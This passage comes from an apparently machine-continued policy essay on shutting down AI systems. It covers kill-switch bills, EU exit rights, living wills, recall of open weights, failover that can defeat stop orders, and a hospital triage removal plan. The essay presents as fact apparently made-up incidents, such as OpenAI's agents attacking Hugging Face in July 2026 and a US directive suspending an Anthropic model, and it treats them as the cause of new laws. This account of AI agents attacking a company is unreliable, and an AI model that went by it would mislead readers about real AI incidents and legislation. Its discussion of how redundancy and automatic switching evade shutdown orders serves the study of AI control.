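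Montana's legislature made similar cuts to a bill before passing it. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) dealt with both resistance and dependence. It required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback every year so that the facility could keep running without AI. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The enacted law, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), also lacks the fallback requirement. It requires a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator may write after it has started using the system.

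### The federal bills

Congress returned to the idea after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), an announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in a House committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before new members took office in January.

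The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, once it has consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the government could match its response to the severity of the incident. This flexibility matters when people depend on an AI system, because a hospital, for example, might cope much better with a slower system than with none.

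The bill has gaps, though. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no such revenue, so the bill might not cover it when people know least about it, unless the department treats it as a version of an older system.

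Other proposals are no further along. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling AI agents. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, and eight days later Congressman Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill with the same name. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection.

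| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Ability to stop | Preparation for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Required for high-risk systems | A halt in a safe state |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Applicable since August | The Commission may request withdrawal or recall | None specified |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Required for what the developer controls | The developer considers critical infrastructure |
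| California SB 53 | Law | Not required | Not required |
| Montana SB 212, as introduced | Amended before it passed | Required for critical infrastructure | A tested fallback |
| Montana SB 212, as enacted | Law | Not required | A risk management policy |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Required for large commercial systems | A slowdown may replace a shutdown |

### The ability to leave

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to change provider. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. If the travel agency gave notice on 1 March, it could leave by the end of May. A provider that can show the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching.

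The Act's definition of a cloud service doesn't mention AI models. It probably covers a hosted model that customers use on demand from a shared pool of computers, but a provider could dispute that. The agency could take its prompts and stored records with it, but it would have no right to the old model's weights, and the new model might respond differently to the same prompts. The Act requires a provider to help the customer achieve equivalent results only for basic infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage. It therefore reduces some switching costs, but the agency would still have to do much of the retesting. In November 2025, the Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services and for smaller providers with older contracts.

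Financial firms have stricter duties. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they need an exit plan for any outside digital service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another provider or bring them in-house. The firm must test the plan well enough and review it periodically. A bank that uses a hosted model to block fraudulent payments would almost certainly need such a plan, because the Act defines digital services broadly.

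But the bank can satisfy the plan by moving to another AI supplier, so the plan may reduce the bank's dependence on a product but not on the function.

European regulators also supervise some technology suppliers directly. In November 2025, they designated 19 as critical to finance, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No company whose main business is developing AI models was on the list, though some of the 19 sell access to such models.

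The United Kingdom has a comparable regime for "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Under rules in force since January 2025, such a supplier must test its resilience, report incidents, and prepare for an orderly end to its services, but only after the Treasury designates it. An AI company could qualify, but in January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury hadn't yet designated anyone.

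In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. It said contracts should provide for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear prices. The guidance excludes AI in national security systems, so it didn't cover Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, where the Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using it.

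### Living wills

Banks' resolution plans, often called living wills, could be a model for AI suppliers. After the financial crisis of 2008, the United States required its largest banks to explain how they could go bankrupt without disrupting the services that others rely on. A bank must identify its critical operations and show how they would continue or wind down. If regulators find a plan deficient and the bank doesn't correct it, they can restrict the bank's growth. In April 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America.

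An AI supplier's living will would list the hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on each model. It would set out how long the supplier could keep the model running for them after withdrawing it from everyone else, who would pay for this, and where their work would go afterwards. The supplier would first have to identify these customers. That information would also have helped a developer comply with SB 1047's duty to consider critical infrastructure.

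The banking precedent is only partly reassuring. When Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan, or living will, for the bank, but they arranged an emergency takeover by UBS instead. The plan may still have given them a credible alternative, but nobody learned whether it would have worked. A living will for an AI supplier would therefore need a rehearsal with real customers.

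| Regime | Does it cover AI services? | Type of dependence it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Probably, if the customer uses a hosted model as a cloud service | On a product |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Yes, if the service supports a critical function at a financial firm | Mainly on a product |
| UK critical third parties | Only if the Treasury designates the supplier | On a product |
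| US purchasing guidance | Yes, for federal agencies outside national security systems | On a product |
| US resolution plans | No, they apply to banks | None for AI, except as a model |

### Open weights and recall

Open-weight models make it easier for users to leave a provider, but they also make a model harder to shut down. A hospital can keep using its own copy even if a foreign government cuts off exports, but an attempt to remove the model everywhere is almost certain to fail.

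A recall order can't resolve this. The Commission could request that a developer stop distributing a model, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. SB 1047 kept its requirement feasible by limiting a full shutdown to copies the developer controlled, so a developer that had published its weights could comply fully while the model kept running elsewhere.

Escrow would be a compromise. Software buyers sometimes have a supplier deposit its source code with a trustee, who releases it to them if the supplier fails. A developer could similarly deposit a model's weights, and the trustee could give copies to named hospitals if the service ended. The hospitals would need suitable computers and staff to run them, but the weights would not become public. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group has them, though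 this would be extremely difficult to verify. Escrow therefore leaves p lower than with a hosted service but higher than with publication.

A developer could also wait before publishing the weights. Suppose open weights would be worth 10 units a year to users over the next three years, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would do 400 units of harm once nobody can recall it. Publishing at once has an expected value of 30 − 0.1 × 400 = −10. If the developer offers the model only as a hosted service for the first year, it gives up 10 units but has, say, a 75% chance of finding any such flaw. The probability that it finds no flaw and publishes is then 0.925, and the expected value is 0.925 × 20 − 0.025 × 400 = 8.5, ignoring any harm during the hosted year.

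With a 2% chance of a flaw, publishing at once is worth 22 and waiting is worth 17.7, so publishing at once is better. The best policy depends on the model, so a single rule for all open-weight models would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### Redundancy and the missing plug

A hospital that connects its software to three suppliers will rarely lose its AI, but it must stop three systems to remove it. Suppose each stop order has a 0.9 chance of working, the chances are independent, and the harm continues unless all three succeed. Then p is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Let H be 2 and N be 12, as before, with D at 20 and E, the loss from forcing the stop, at 0. With one supplier, removal would prevent 21.6 units of harm for a loss of 20, so it is worth attempting. With three, it would prevent only about 17.5 for the same loss, so the hospital would keep using AI.

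This applies when the hospital wants to stop using AI for the work altogether. If only one model is faulty, the two spare suppliers reduce D almost to zero and make that model much easier to remove.

Redundancy is common even without a second supplier. Axios says that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not shut them down. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

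Automatic switching between cloud companies can also defeat a legitimate shutdown order. Suppose a regulator orders one cloud company to stop running a dangerous model. A hospital's software treats the stop as an outage and sends its work to another cloud company that hosts the same model. The model is processing patients' records again within seconds, though nobody has disobeyed the order.

Engineers could prevent a hospital's software from switching to another copy of a stopped model by making stop orders distinguishable from failures. Each order would carry a digital signature and name the model, and the software would check a register of these orders before switching. If the model were listed, the software could switch only to a different one. The hospital would also need a list of every place it runs AI, stored where the AI can't alter it.

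The register creates a smaller version of the original conflict, because an attacker who forged an order could stop every hospital at once. Requiring two officials to sign each order would make that harder. The hospital must also decide what its software does when it can't reach the register. Ordinary systems should probably keep working, since a broken register would otherwise cause the outage that redundancy was meant to prevent, but stopping is safer for an agent that might block the connection itself.

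### Who holds the switch

American politicians disagree about who should control the shutdown of an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the final say to a government department. Senator John Kennedy wants to leave the decision to the companies that own the models, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports kill switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates considers them insufficient without continuous monitoring. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified.

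Both proposals have weaknesses. A company loses revenue when it stops a popular model, so it may wait too long. A government doesn't have that problem, but it may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. A stop can also hurt some customers much more than others. Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller firms are more likely to depend on the same few models and therefore have more to lose.

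Foreign users are in an even weaker position because they can't vote out the government that controls the switch. Suppose a country relies on an American model. Each year, there is a 2% chance of an emergency in which stopping the model promptly would spare the country 500 units of harm, an average benefit of 10. There is also a 15% chance that the United States will cut off the service by mistake or to apply pressure, causing 100 units of harm, an average loss of 15. The country would be better off with a model that nobody abroad can stop, if it could get an equally good one at no extra expense.

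Governments and institutions already act on such fears. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. A country that feels exposed to an AI cut-off can similarly run open-weight models on its own computers. If many countries do this, a power meant to make dangerous models easier to stop will have encouraged the spread of copies that nobody can recall.

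The ability to leave can reduce this conflict. If the country in the example had a fallback that reduced its loss from 100 to 30, its expected loss from a cut-off would be 4.5 a year. Even if the fallback cost another 3 a year, the total of 7.5 would be less than the benefit of 10, so the country could accept the American stop power. Governments that want such a power should therefore want other countries to have good fallbacks, even though this gives them less leverage.

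Rules about how a government may use the power would help too. A law could require written evidence, prompt review by a court, and a transition period for hospitals and other critical users when the danger allows it. The AI Kill Switch Act's graduated response partly does this. The Act provides for consultation with the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, but not with anyone from the countries that an order might affect. A duty to warn those countries would be an easy improvement.

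### A removal plan for emergency triage

Suppose an emergency department sees 150 patients a day. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and an AI system assigns one of five levels of urgency. The numbers below are invented, but a hospital could replace them with its own.

**Who may order a stop.** The senior nurse on duty can stop the system for 12 hours without asking anyone. She has a control that cuts the system's connection and cancels its passwords, so she doesn't have to find an engineer at night. The medical director must decide within those 12 hours whether it stays off, and can restart it only if a doctor who had no part in buying it agrees. If an order comes from outside, the nurse calls the supplier or regulator back on a number the hospital already has. These arrangements raise p and lower E.

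**A tested fallback** lowers D. If the AI stops, nurses assign urgency by hand using an established scale, such as the Manchester Triage System, which emergency departments used long before they had AI. A separate computer saves the list of waiting patients every five minutes, so staff don't lose the queue.

**Staff practice.** Practice lowers D further, so each nurse assesses ten patients a month before seeing the AI's answer and works one full shift a quarter without it. New nurses learn to triage by hand before they use the AI.

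**A second supplier.** The hospital keeps a contract for a different model hosted by a different cloud company, and tests that model every month on 200 past cases. This lowers D if the fault is in the first product. If a court bans AI triage or both models fail, the second contract doesn't lower D any further than the fallback and practice already have.

With H at 2 and N at 12, the measures change the decision as follows. Each row includes the measures above it.

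| Measure | p | D | E | Harm prevented | Price | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 30 | 4 | 19.2 | 34 | Keep |
| Clear authority and a working stop control | 0.95 | 30 | 2 | 22.8 | 32 | Keep |
| Tested fallback | 0.95 | 22 | 2 | 22.8 | 24 | Keep |
| Staff practice | 0.95 | 14 | 2 | 22.8 | 16 | Remove |
| Second supplier, if only the first product is at fault | 0.95 | 6 | 2 | 22.8 | 8 | Remove |

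A better stop control alone does little here, because the hospital's main problem is dependence. The fallback isn't quite enough either until nurses have practised using it.

The hospital then tests the plan with a timed removal exercise twice a year. A senior doctor who isn't counted among the staff on duty watches for danger to patients and can end the exercise at any time.

| Time after the order | What should have happened |
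|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Every connection to the AI system is closed |
| 10 minutes | A nurse has triaged the first patient by hand |
| 1 hour | Nurses have rechecked everyone who was already waiting |
| 12 hours | Nurses have assessed all urgent patients on time throughout the shift |
| 16 hours | The second supplier's system is ready for use |
| 24 hours | An inspector has searched for anything still using the old system |

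This exercise differs from ordinary practice at working without AI because an inspector checks the network for forgotten connections, asks whether anyone used a private chatbot, and tries to restart the old system with its cancelled passwords.

The exercise replaces guesses about the rule's terms with measurements, though it doesn't directly change the terms themselves. Suppose the inspector finds that the billing software was still sending records to the old model, and that nurses fell behind in the evening. The hospital might revise p from 0.95 to 0.85 and D, without the second supplier, from 14 to 18. Removal would then prevent a loss of 20.4 but cause a loss of 20, which is far too small a margin to rely on. The hospital would know to disconnect the billing software and train more nurses for evening shifts.

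EU law would require only parts of this plan. Article 14 will require the stop control, and the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires hospitals to plan for business continuity and crises. Neither specifically requires a timed removal of an AI system. Montana's original bill came closer because it combined the ability to disable AI with a tested way of working without it.

Suppose the fallback and practice cost 1 unit a year, since the nurses already work there, and the second supplier costs 2. If the first supplier suddenly withdrew its model, the fallback and practice would reduce the hospital's loss from 30 to 14, so they would be worth paying for if the yearly chance of a withdrawal were above one in 16. The second supplier would reduce the loss by another 8, so it would be worth paying for if that chance were above one in four. A hospital that can't afford the whole plan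 should therefore probably start with the fallback and practice.
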